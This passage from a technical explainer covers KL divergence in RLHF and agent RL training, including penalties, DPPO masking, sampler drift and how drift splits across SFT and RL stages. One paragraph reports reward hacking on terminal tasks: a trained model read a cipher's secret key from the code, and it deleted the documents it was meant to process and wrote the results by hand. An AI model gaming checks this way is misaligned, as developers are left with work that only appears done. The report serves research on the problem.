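Win rates were highest at a KL of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token and fell significantly beyond that. Over a 200-token answer, this range is 10 to 24 nats, not far from the totals in OpenAI's papers. Sun and colleagues measured the KL over the full vocabulary on 28,000 tokens from the evaluation data. If the trained models did not write that text, the figures do not measure drift on the models' own responses. Reward grew linearly with the square root of KL up to about 0.16 nats per token, then flattened or fell.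 The team reached a KL that high only by running a version that rewarded divergence.

The LoRA model trained without a penalty was also slightly less accurate. In biographies of 183 people, 38.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.4% for the LoRA model with a penalty, 39.7% for the SFT model and 34.5% for AlpacaFarm's published PPO model. The model without a penalty wrote longer biographies, at 218 tokens against 171, and the language models that judged the win rates may have favoured length.

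Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA provides enough regularisation. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty. Their runs also had clipping, dropout (which randomly switches off part of the trained layers during training) and a limited number of steps, which could also have limited drift. KL still grew sixfold, so freezing most of the weights did not by itself keep the model close to its reference. Lowering the scaling factor α from 64 to 1 made LoRA's additions to the weights 64 times smaller for the same matrices and cut the win rate by about six points, so a published rank is not enough to tell how tightly LoRA restrained a model.

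### A pessimistic reward model

A developer can instead address the reason for the penalty, which is that reward models score unfamiliar text unreliably. One approach is pessimism, which in offline reinforcement learning (training on a fixed dataset) means giving low scores to outputs whose quality is uncertain from the data. This reduces the reward a model can gain by drifting toward such outputs.

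*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an existing reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the language model against it with no KL penalty or other regularisation. On standard text-generation datasets, the resulting models performed well despite a high KL from the dataset distribution. The adjusted reward model also showed little of the bias towards long responses found in ordinary reward models.

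The paper argues that a penalty excludes good models along with bad ones. If a better model lies 60 nats from the reference, training that a penalty holds to 15 nats will never reach it. PET allows training to reach that model, provided that the pessimistic scores are accurate there. The developer then depends on the reward model to score pessimistically everywhere training can reach, with no separate limit if it fails to do so. The paper's results are on standard text-generation datasets, where a large KL may be easier to tolerate than in a general assistant.

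### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Recent recipes for agents, models that carry out tasks through many actions, have dropped the penalty because it slows learning. Lambert quotes *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, as removing it "to accelerate RL improvement." Moonshot AI used no reference model in training the systems described in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026), which have 1 trillion and 2.8 trillion parameters respectively. Lambert did not work on these systems, so his account of them is second-hand.

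He did co-write the TMax paper. The project trained open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on terminal tasks, using a reward based only on the outcome. Its 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

Lambert reports that a small penalty lowered the reward in this recipe even though it made collapses less severe, and response length may explain why. TMax allows up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls per attempt. If a model drifts by only 0.001 nats per token, an attempt with 20,000 generated tokens accumulates 20 nats. With β = 0.05, a penalty in the reward would then subtract a full point, which is as much as the model earns by solving a task. The same coefficient would have little effect on a 48-token summary. The institute's code puts its penalty in the loss, so this arithmetic doesn't describe the TMax experiment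 exactly, but a developer who adds the usual penalty to an agent's reward would face this problem.

### Drift from the model that wrote the samples

Runs still collapsed after the developers removed the penalty. Ivison and colleagues report that runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and Lambert attributes this kind of failure mainly to drift from the model that produced the training samples. In TMax, training was stable with fewer than five assistant turns per attempt and became less stable with more than ten.

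This drift comes from out-of-date samples, repeated updates on one batch, and small differences between the sampling and training software. Terminal tasks make out-of-date samples more likely because each attempt can take a long time, and TMax allows samples to be up to four updates old. Ivison and colleagues reduced the software difference in Qwen 3.5 by storing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision.

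Long responses make the same mismatch more serious. Training has samples from one model, $\mu$, and uses them to estimate the gain in another, $\pi$. Qi, Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on the error of that estimate. The true gain is at least the estimated gain minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, $T$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation between the two models at any position. Total variation is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The error term grows with $T^2$, so a 20,000-token response needs a total variation about 20 times smaller than a 1,000-token response for the same guarantee.

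The formula describes a worst case. With a maximum reward of 1 and 20,000 tokens, keeping the error below 0.1 would require a total variation of about 0.00001 at every position. Models train successfully with practical recipes that allow shifts thousands of times larger. The formula is useful for understanding why longer responses are riskier, but not for choosing a threshold.

A penalty measured from the original model doesn't control this mismatch directly, since two models can each be close to the original and still differ from each other at important tokens. It may help indirectly, as it did when Shah and colleagues trained on out-of-date samples. An average can also hide the problem. Microsoft (2026) describes instability that begins when a tool call's result leads a model into situations the reference policy rarely covers. It can build up over a long task while overall KL, entropy and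 reward all look normal.

### Masking by measured divergence

PPO's clipping is meant to limit drift from the sampler, but it measures drift by one token's probability ratio, which varies a great deal for rare tokens. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), by Qi, Zhou and colleagues, replaces that ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the model being trained and the sampler at that token's position.

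DPPO ignores the update for a sampled token if the divergence already exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. It always applies updates that move the probability back towards its value under the sampler.

Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all unsampled tokens into one. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The table applies both rules to the paper's two example tokens, with a PPO range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a DPPO threshold of 0.1, the value in TMax. It assumes training is still pushing each token in the direction shown.

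| Sampler's probability | Current probability | Ratio | PPO | Absolute change | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | blocks | 0.0099 | allows |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | allows | 0.19 | blocks |

PPO stops a rare token from rising further when it has gained less than 1% of the probability, but allows a common token to lose 19%. The other rule does the opposite. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes it as limiting the absolute shift in probability instead of the relative shift.

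The grouped estimate is never greater than the true divergence, and it can miss changes among the tokens the model did not sample. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately performed about the same in tests, so this gap seems to matter little in practice.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues also looked for the updates that cause collapse. They started with an unstable method and blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token from a poor response when that probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, and blocking them stabilised training. Training remained unstable with a threshold of 0.8. Blocking also failed when the team measured the fall from probabilities that the training software had recomputed, because that comparison leaves out the difference between the training software and the program that generated the responses.

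In larger tests with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO on math problems. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) keeps the threshold but replaces the direction test, which still relies on the ratio of the sampled token, with one derived from the divergence itself. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 and Kimi teams use related methods that mask tokens whose probabilities have moved too far.

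DPPO restrains movement from the sampler, so it sets no maximum on drift from the original model. It can permit faster drift than PPO for rare tokens. The token that needed 47 rounds to rise from a probability of one in 10,000 to one half under PPO's limit could do so in about five rounds if each round added 0.1 to its probability.

A recipe without a KL penalty can therefore contain many restraints. These are the main ones in TMax:

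| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, constant | limits the change in each step |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1.0 | scales down unusually large gradients |
| Training length | 500 steps, with an evaluation every 100 | allows the team to choose an earlier checkpoint |
| Attempts per task | 32 | makes the comparison between attempts less noisy |
| DPPO threshold | 0.1 | blocks updates that move a token too far from the sampler |
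| KL coefficient | 0 | none |

More attempts per task reduced collapses in early experiments. Better infrastructure for running the tasks sometimes allowed smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. A KL penalty does not reduce the noise that comes from too few attempts or poor infrastructure.

### Where the penalty still has a case

The argument for keeping the penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a learned model, which can give high scores to nonsense. Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role because rewards that a program can check are much less prone to overoptimisation. Another argument for the penalty is that it acts on every response, while early stopping needs a reliable measure of quality, which may require expensive human judgements.

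Gao and colleagues' penalty gave no better trade-off between true quality and drift than stopping training early, which weakens this argument. Learned rewards can also work with DPPO. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained two open models of 4 and 9 billion parameters against a public reward model, and DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO on both. The 4-billion-parameter model then won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, which is independent evidence that its answers were good. But the experiment compared two update rules, so it doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have improved either.

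Models can exploit even checkable rewards. When the TMax team used a language model to examine its 14,601 original tasks, the model judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% exposed the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench from 59.8% to 65.6%. A small manual check of the final 9-billion-parameter model still found two clear attempts to cheat, both of which scored zero. In one, the model read a secret key from the cipher's own code instead of breaking the cipher. In the other, it deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholders and wrote the results by hand.

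A KL penalty would probably have done little about either case. Reading a variable or writing a file by hand takes ordinary code that the original model could easily have produced, so the divergence might be small.

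## How much of the divergence comes from each training stage

Almost all published KL figures measure the RLHF model's divergence from a supervised model, so they leave out whatever supervised fine-tuning had already changed. Adding a separate KL figure for each stage would not give the total divergence from the pretrained model. To work out how much each stage contributes, a developer needs probabilities from the pretrained, supervised and RLHF models for the same responses.

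### Why the stages do not add up

With $b$ for the base model, $s$ for the SFT model and $p$ for the final model, the split given earlier is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)+\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{s}{b}\Big]$$

The last term is not KL(SFT‖base), which averages over the SFT model's own responses instead of the final model's.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The table gives each model's probabilities and the log-ratios between them.

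| Response | Base | SFT | Final | log(final/SFT) | log(SFT/base) | log(final/base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.099 | −0.847 | −1.946 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.348 | 1.099 | 1.447 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

Averaging the last three columns with the final model's probabilities gives 0.152 nats from reinforcement learning, 0.849 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and 1.001 in total. KL(SFT‖base) is only 0.405 because the SFT model gives response B less weight than the final model does. Adding the two stages' KL divergences would therefore give 0.557, little more than half the true total.

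The sum falls short because reinforcement learning continued a change that supervised fine-tuning had begun. For the optimal model under a KL penalty, the size of this effect follows from the reward. With $t=1/\beta$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{s}{b}\Big]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\Big(r,\ \log\frac{s}{b}\Big)$$

At $t=0$ the final model is the SFT model, so the supervised part equals KL(SFT‖base). As the penalty weakens, the supervised part grows as long as the reward model gives higher scores to responses that supervised fine-tuning made more likely. This is probably common, because developers tend to want the same qualities in demonstrations and preferred responses. The supervised part can therefore grow during reinforcement learning even though the SFT model is frozen.

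Reinforcement learning can also undo the earlier change. The next table keeps the same base and SFT models and compares two final models.

| Final model's probabilities (A, B, C) | KL(final‖SFT) | Average of log(SFT/base) | KL(final‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 1.001 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.208 | −0.179 | 0.029 |

The second model is further from the SFT model than the first model is, but about 34 times closer to the base model in KL divergence. A penalty measured from the SFT model would therefore be larger for the second model.

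The split also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the responses are sampled from the base model, the total is KL(base‖final), the supervised part becomes a true KL divergence, and the reinforcement learning part an average of log-ratios.

| Responses sampled from | Supervised part | Reinforcement learning part | Total | Supervised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.849 | 0.152 | 1.001 | 85% |
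| Base model | 0.373 | 0.769 | 1.142 | 33% |

For the same three models, sampling from the base instead of the final model reverses which stage appears to contribute more. Sampling from the final model is useful for studying the text that users will see, and it matches the direction of the RLHF penalty. To study what the model used to write and no longer does, it is better to sample from the base.

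### Sample once, score three times

Measuring the split takes one more scoring pass than an ordinary KL measurement:

```
for each prompt x:
    y  = sample(final, x, temperature = 1)
    lf = log-probability of y under final, given x
    ls = log-probability of y under SFT, given x
    lb = log-probability of y under base, given x
    record lf - ls and ls - lb

reinforcement learning part = mean of (lf - ls)
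supervised part             = mean of (ls - lb)
total                       = sum of the two parts
```

Each further stage, such as DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, adds one model to score and one more difference, and the differences always sum to the total. To find how far the model had moved before reinforcement learning began, a developer has to sample a second set of responses from the SFT model and average log(SFT/base) over them.

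The "SFT model" in this calculation must be the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started. For InstructGPT, that checkpoint differs from the supervised baseline in the published comparisons.

Only the plain log-ratio and its full-vocabulary version work for the supervised part. The half-square and the corrected log-ratio assume the samples come from the model in the numerator, but here they come from a third model. In the three-response example, the half-square gives 0.549 and the corrected log-ratio gives 0.416, but the correct value is 0.849. Neither can be negative, so neither can show when reinforcement learning has undone the supervised change.

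The base model's prompt can also be formatted in different ways. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, which a pretrained model may never have seen. A developer can give the base model the same markers or rewrite the prompt as ordinary text. The split is exact either way, but the choice changes the supervised part and the total, not the reinforcement learning part. The end-of-turn token can add a lot to the supervised part, so it helps to report that token's share separately.

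None of the studies below gives the full breakdown by training stage, because each measures one pair of models at a time or a related quantity. For example, Qi and colleagues compare chat models with their base models on harmful answers, which measures the combined effect of all post-training stages.

### How far supervised fine-tuning moves a model

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, measured KL(fine-tuned‖pretrained) for versions of LLaMA-3-8B that they trained to answer factual questions. They sorted the training questions into five groups by how often the pretrained model already completed the fact correctly, from never to more than 75% of the time, and trained separate models on each group, using anywhere from 60 questions to the whole group. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of eight, so 60 questions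 gave about eight updates and 1,920 gave 240.

The team measured the divergence on test questions that the pretrained model had answered reliably. The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 questions to 240, then rose again. The team attributes the high starting value to unstable training on too little data. The later rise was steepest for models trained on facts the pretrained model didn't know or barely knew. The team shows the divergences only on a graph but gives the accuracies as numbers. After 1,920 training questions, the model trained on unknown facts answered 83.5% of these familiar test questions correctly, compared with 93.2% for the model trained on the best-known facts.

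How far the model drifts in the supervised stage depends heavily on the examples, even when the starting model, learning rate and number of updates are the same. Demonstrations that contain facts new to the model probably increase this drift.

These divergences can't stand in for KL(SFT‖base) in the formula above, because they cover only one token per answer and part of the vocabulary. Ye and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely first tokens and rescaled each model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to one. They did this because the pretrained model often began with a word such as "the", which fine-tuning had made less likely.

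The rescaling can greatly reduce the measured divergence. If the pretrained model gives "the" 60%, "Paris" 30% and "London" 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives "Paris" 90% and "London" 10%, the true divergence is 0.99 nats. Leaving out "the" and rescaling the other probabilities reduces it to 0.07 nats. The difference of 0.92 is ln(1/0.4), which comes from moving all the probability onto words to which the pretrained model gave only 40%. Rescaling makes sense for studying knowledge, but supervised fine-tuning also teaches models to begin answers differently, and that change counts in the total drift.

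Ye and colleagues also found that much of the weight change was unnecessary. In the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, they reset the 20% of parameters that had changed most to their pretrained values. This reversed about 92% of the total weight change and raised average accuracy on the test questions from 45.0% to 54.8%. Resetting 40% cut accuracy to 22% and 7% for two of the other training groups. A supervised stage can evidently move a model's weights much further than its task requires, although the output probabilities may not change proportionally.

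### Two methods from the same starting point

A different design is to train two copies of the same starting model on the same task, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Because the two methods are applied separately rather than in consecutive stages, comparing the copies shows which method moves a model further for the same gain.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. Because a single run of each method could be misleading, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best available trade-offs between the new task and older skills. They tested the older skills on six public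 benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for programming.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on older tasks stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task but lowered scores on older ones. This loss was largest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops on older tasks.

The team then looked for a quantity that predicted the loss. KL(initial‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task, did so consistently, while changes in the weights, the sparsity of updates and the rank of the gradients did not.

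The strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment in which the team trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. When the team plotted forgetting of the clothing images against KL, models from both methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation ($R^2=0.96$). For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71, and the team attributes the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The 0.96 that Lambert quotes in his textbook comes from the toy experiment.

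A run without a KL penalty can stay closer to its starting model than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues, like Lambert, attribute this to the source of the training text, since supervised examples can require the model to write in ways it rarely would on its own. When Shenfeld's team compared four training methods, the two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model than the two that learned from fixed data.

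### The drift that any improvement requires

Some of the divergence is unavoidable. The minimum for a given gain in accuracy, which set the lower limits for Shah and colleagues' runs, depends only on the accuracy before training, $a_0$, and the accuracy after, $a_1$. With the trained model first, it is

$$a_1\ln\frac{a_1}{a_0}+(1-a_1)\ln\frac{1-a_1}{1-a_0}$$

A model reaches this minimum by raising the probability of every correct response by one factor and lowering the probability of every wrong response by another. Swapping $a_0$ and $a_1$ gives the minimum KL divergence with the starting model as the first argument. The table shows both minimums for a model that starts at 30% accuracy.

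| Accuracy after training | KL(trained‖initial) at least | KL(initial‖trained) at least |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| 100% | 1.20 | no finite value |

When two methods reach equal accuracy, the minimum KL the task required is the same, so any difference in their measured KL comes from changes that didn't affect whether answers were correct. The last column also shows a weakness of putting the starting model first in the KL divergence. If training eliminates a mistake that the starting model sometimes made, the divergence is infinite, so very accurate models can appear to have drifted a great deal.

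In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect model closest to the starting model and used it to label the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The team concludes that the distribution a model learns, not the training algorithm, determines how much it forgets.

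### Learning from fixed copies of the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained for two epochs on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, general knowledge, or Countdown, a number puzzle. The team then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

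One group of supervised models trained on answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and another trained on the starting model's own answers. Both groups saw only correct answers, and both forgot more than the models trained with GRPO. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but those models didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more epochs.

The result for training on the model's own answers is harder to explain than the other result. Among models that always answer correctly, the one with the lowest KL(trained ‖ starting) is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. The training examples came from that same distribution, so these models should have forgotten little if the target distribution alone determined forgetting.

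The most likely reason is that the examples were a limited sample from that distribution. A model that trains for two epochs on a few fixed answers learns to favour them, and the many other correct answers lose probability. The toy task avoided this problem because it had only ten possible labels. Consistent with this explanation, supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, although those answers were always slightly out of date.

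The team also tested whether GRPO's KL penalty explained its advantage. The trade-off between gain and forgetting was similar with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore seems to have done little to preserve these models' older skills, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results at β = 0. Because the test compared accuracy, it can't show whether the penalty reduced the KL itself.

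Chen and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as minimising KL(optimal‖model) and reinforcement learning as minimising KL(model‖optimal). Both divergences measure how far the model is from an ideal model for the task, not how far it has moved from its starting point.

The team compared the two directions of KL divergence by simulating training with bell curves on a line. The ideal distribution had one bump for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model started as a single bell curve over the old bump, minimising KL(optimal‖model) preserved more of the old knowledge. By the time the model overlapped 90% of the new bump, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one, compared with 0.70 when minimising KL(model‖optimal). When the model had two bell curves, the ranking reversed. Minimising KL(optimal‖model) drew probability away from the old bump and lost 0.12 of the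 overlap, while minimising KL(model‖optimal) mostly moved the second curve into place and left the first alone. The team argues that real language models are more like the second case. The simulation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how many nats a language model would move.

All these models were already instruction-tuned and were learning one narrow extra task. The supervised stage of an RLHF pipeline instead starts from a pretrained model that doesn't yet answer questions reliably, and it has to teach the format of a conversation as well as its content. The results suggest that this stage, which usually trains on text the model didn't write, moves a model further per unit of improvement than reinforcement learning does. They don't establish how much of a pipeline's total drift comes from each stage, because the two stages have different amounts of improvement to make. The OLMo-2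 run from the base model had no supervised stage, so all of its drift came from reinforcement learning.

### Where the two methods change a response

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning token by token, using models trained separately from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. Two were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser upper limit on clipping, and the other used a more restrictive recipe called SimpleRL. The supervised model trained for five epochs on 42,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, another company's model.

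The team sampled answers to problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and compared each trained model with the base at every token. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two models' KL divergences from their mean distribution. Their top-p cut of 0.7 could have made the KL divergence infinite, but Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

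More than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model after DAPO, and more than 98% had almost none after SimpleRL. Divergence tended to be largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, raised divergence throughout the response, and more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model. Reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible. Among positions with a divergence above 0.1, only about 5% of the DAPO model's top choices had a probability below 1% under the base model.

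Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether the changed positions mattered. They generated text with the base model but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed by more than a set threshold. They also ran the reverse, generating text with the trained model and drawing tokens from the base model where the two differed. The figures below are for the 2024 problems and count only swaps that changed the token.

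| Model | Writer | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base | 3.9%, about 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | trained | 5%, about 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | base | 7.8%, about 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | trained | 10.1%, about 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens were enough to add or remove the whole gain from SimpleRL. In such a model, the average KL per token over a long answer would be small and would not show which positions produced the improvement.

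The total KL divergence over a response can still be large when only a small share of its tokens change. The figures for responses written by the DAPO model imply a length of roughly 1,700 tokens, so the 17% that changed would be about 290 tokens. If the KL divergence at each of those averaged 0.1 nats, the total would be about 29 nats per response, more than either of OpenAI's final summarisers reached in 48 tokens.

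Jensen–Shannon divergence can't be split between the stages either. In the three-response example, it is 0.093 between the base and SFT models, 0.041 between the SFT and final models, and 0.239 between the base and final models. The two stages again add up to much less than the total, and no simple average of log-ratios accounts for the difference, because each comparison uses its own midpoint.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because the supervised examples came from another model with its own way of reasoning. The measured drift therefore reflects the source of the text as well as the training method. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, the team didn't match the two methods on accuracy in the token-level comparison. A separate comparison of weights used the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights 2.4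 times as much as reinforcement learning in the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.9 times as much in a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Entropy across three consecutive stages

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared three successive checkpoints from one training pipeline: the pretrained Mistral 7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and Zephyr, which continues from that version with DPO. Each model answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. At each token, Liu measured entropy, the average of −log(probability) over a model's own next-token choices. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of its next token and high when it spreads its probability widely.

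The average was 1.175 nats per token for the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. Of the total fall of 0.399, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 30% and DPO for 70%. It is tempting to read these as the two stages' shares of the divergence, since both quantities are in nats, but they measure different things. The connection between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[-\log b\big]-H(p)$$

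where $H(p)$ is the final model's entropy. Entropy describes how spread out one model's choices are, and the other term describes how unlikely the base model finds them. A model can switch from one confident answer to another with no change in entropy and a large KL divergence.

In the three-response example, entropy rises from 0.802 nats for the base model to 0.898 after supervised fine-tuning, then falls to 0.518 after reinforcement learning. Measured by entropy, supervised fine-tuning's share of the overall fall would be negative, even though it moves the model 0.405 nats and accounts for 85% of the drift on the final model's responses.

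Liu's measurements are limited even as estimates of entropy. Each model generated its own answers by always choosing the most likely token, so the three averages cover different text. The software returned only the ten most likely tokens at each position, and Liu rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, which caps the entropy at ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The models were 4-bit versions, which store their weights with reduced precision.

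A different measure of variety gives a different split of the change between training stages. Liu drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and counted the groups of similarly worded answers. The table compares the Mistral pipeline with the Tulu 3 pipeline, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and ends with DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

| Checkpoint | Mistral: entropy per token | Mistral: groups among ten answers | Tulu 3: groups among ten answers |
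|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.175 | 9.28 | 9.46 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 8.63 | 9.02 |
| Final | 0.776 | 8.01 | 9.31 |

By this count, supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced the variety of the Mistral model's answers by about the same amount. In Tulu 3, the later stages restored most of the variety that supervised fine-tuning had removed. The two pipelines differ in both their preference data and the added reinforcement learning, so Liu can't say which difference was responsible. The Tulu 3 result is a reason to doubt that every later stage moves a model further from its base.

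Both pipelines have public checkpoints for the base, supervised and final models, so a researcher could measure the full split on either. Scoring 500 responses of 200 tokens takes 100,000 tokens under each of the three models, which is a small job for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models should run at full precision, because compressed weights change the probabilities being compared. In Tulu 3, separating DPO from the reinforcement learning that followed it would require a fourth checkpoint, taken between the two.
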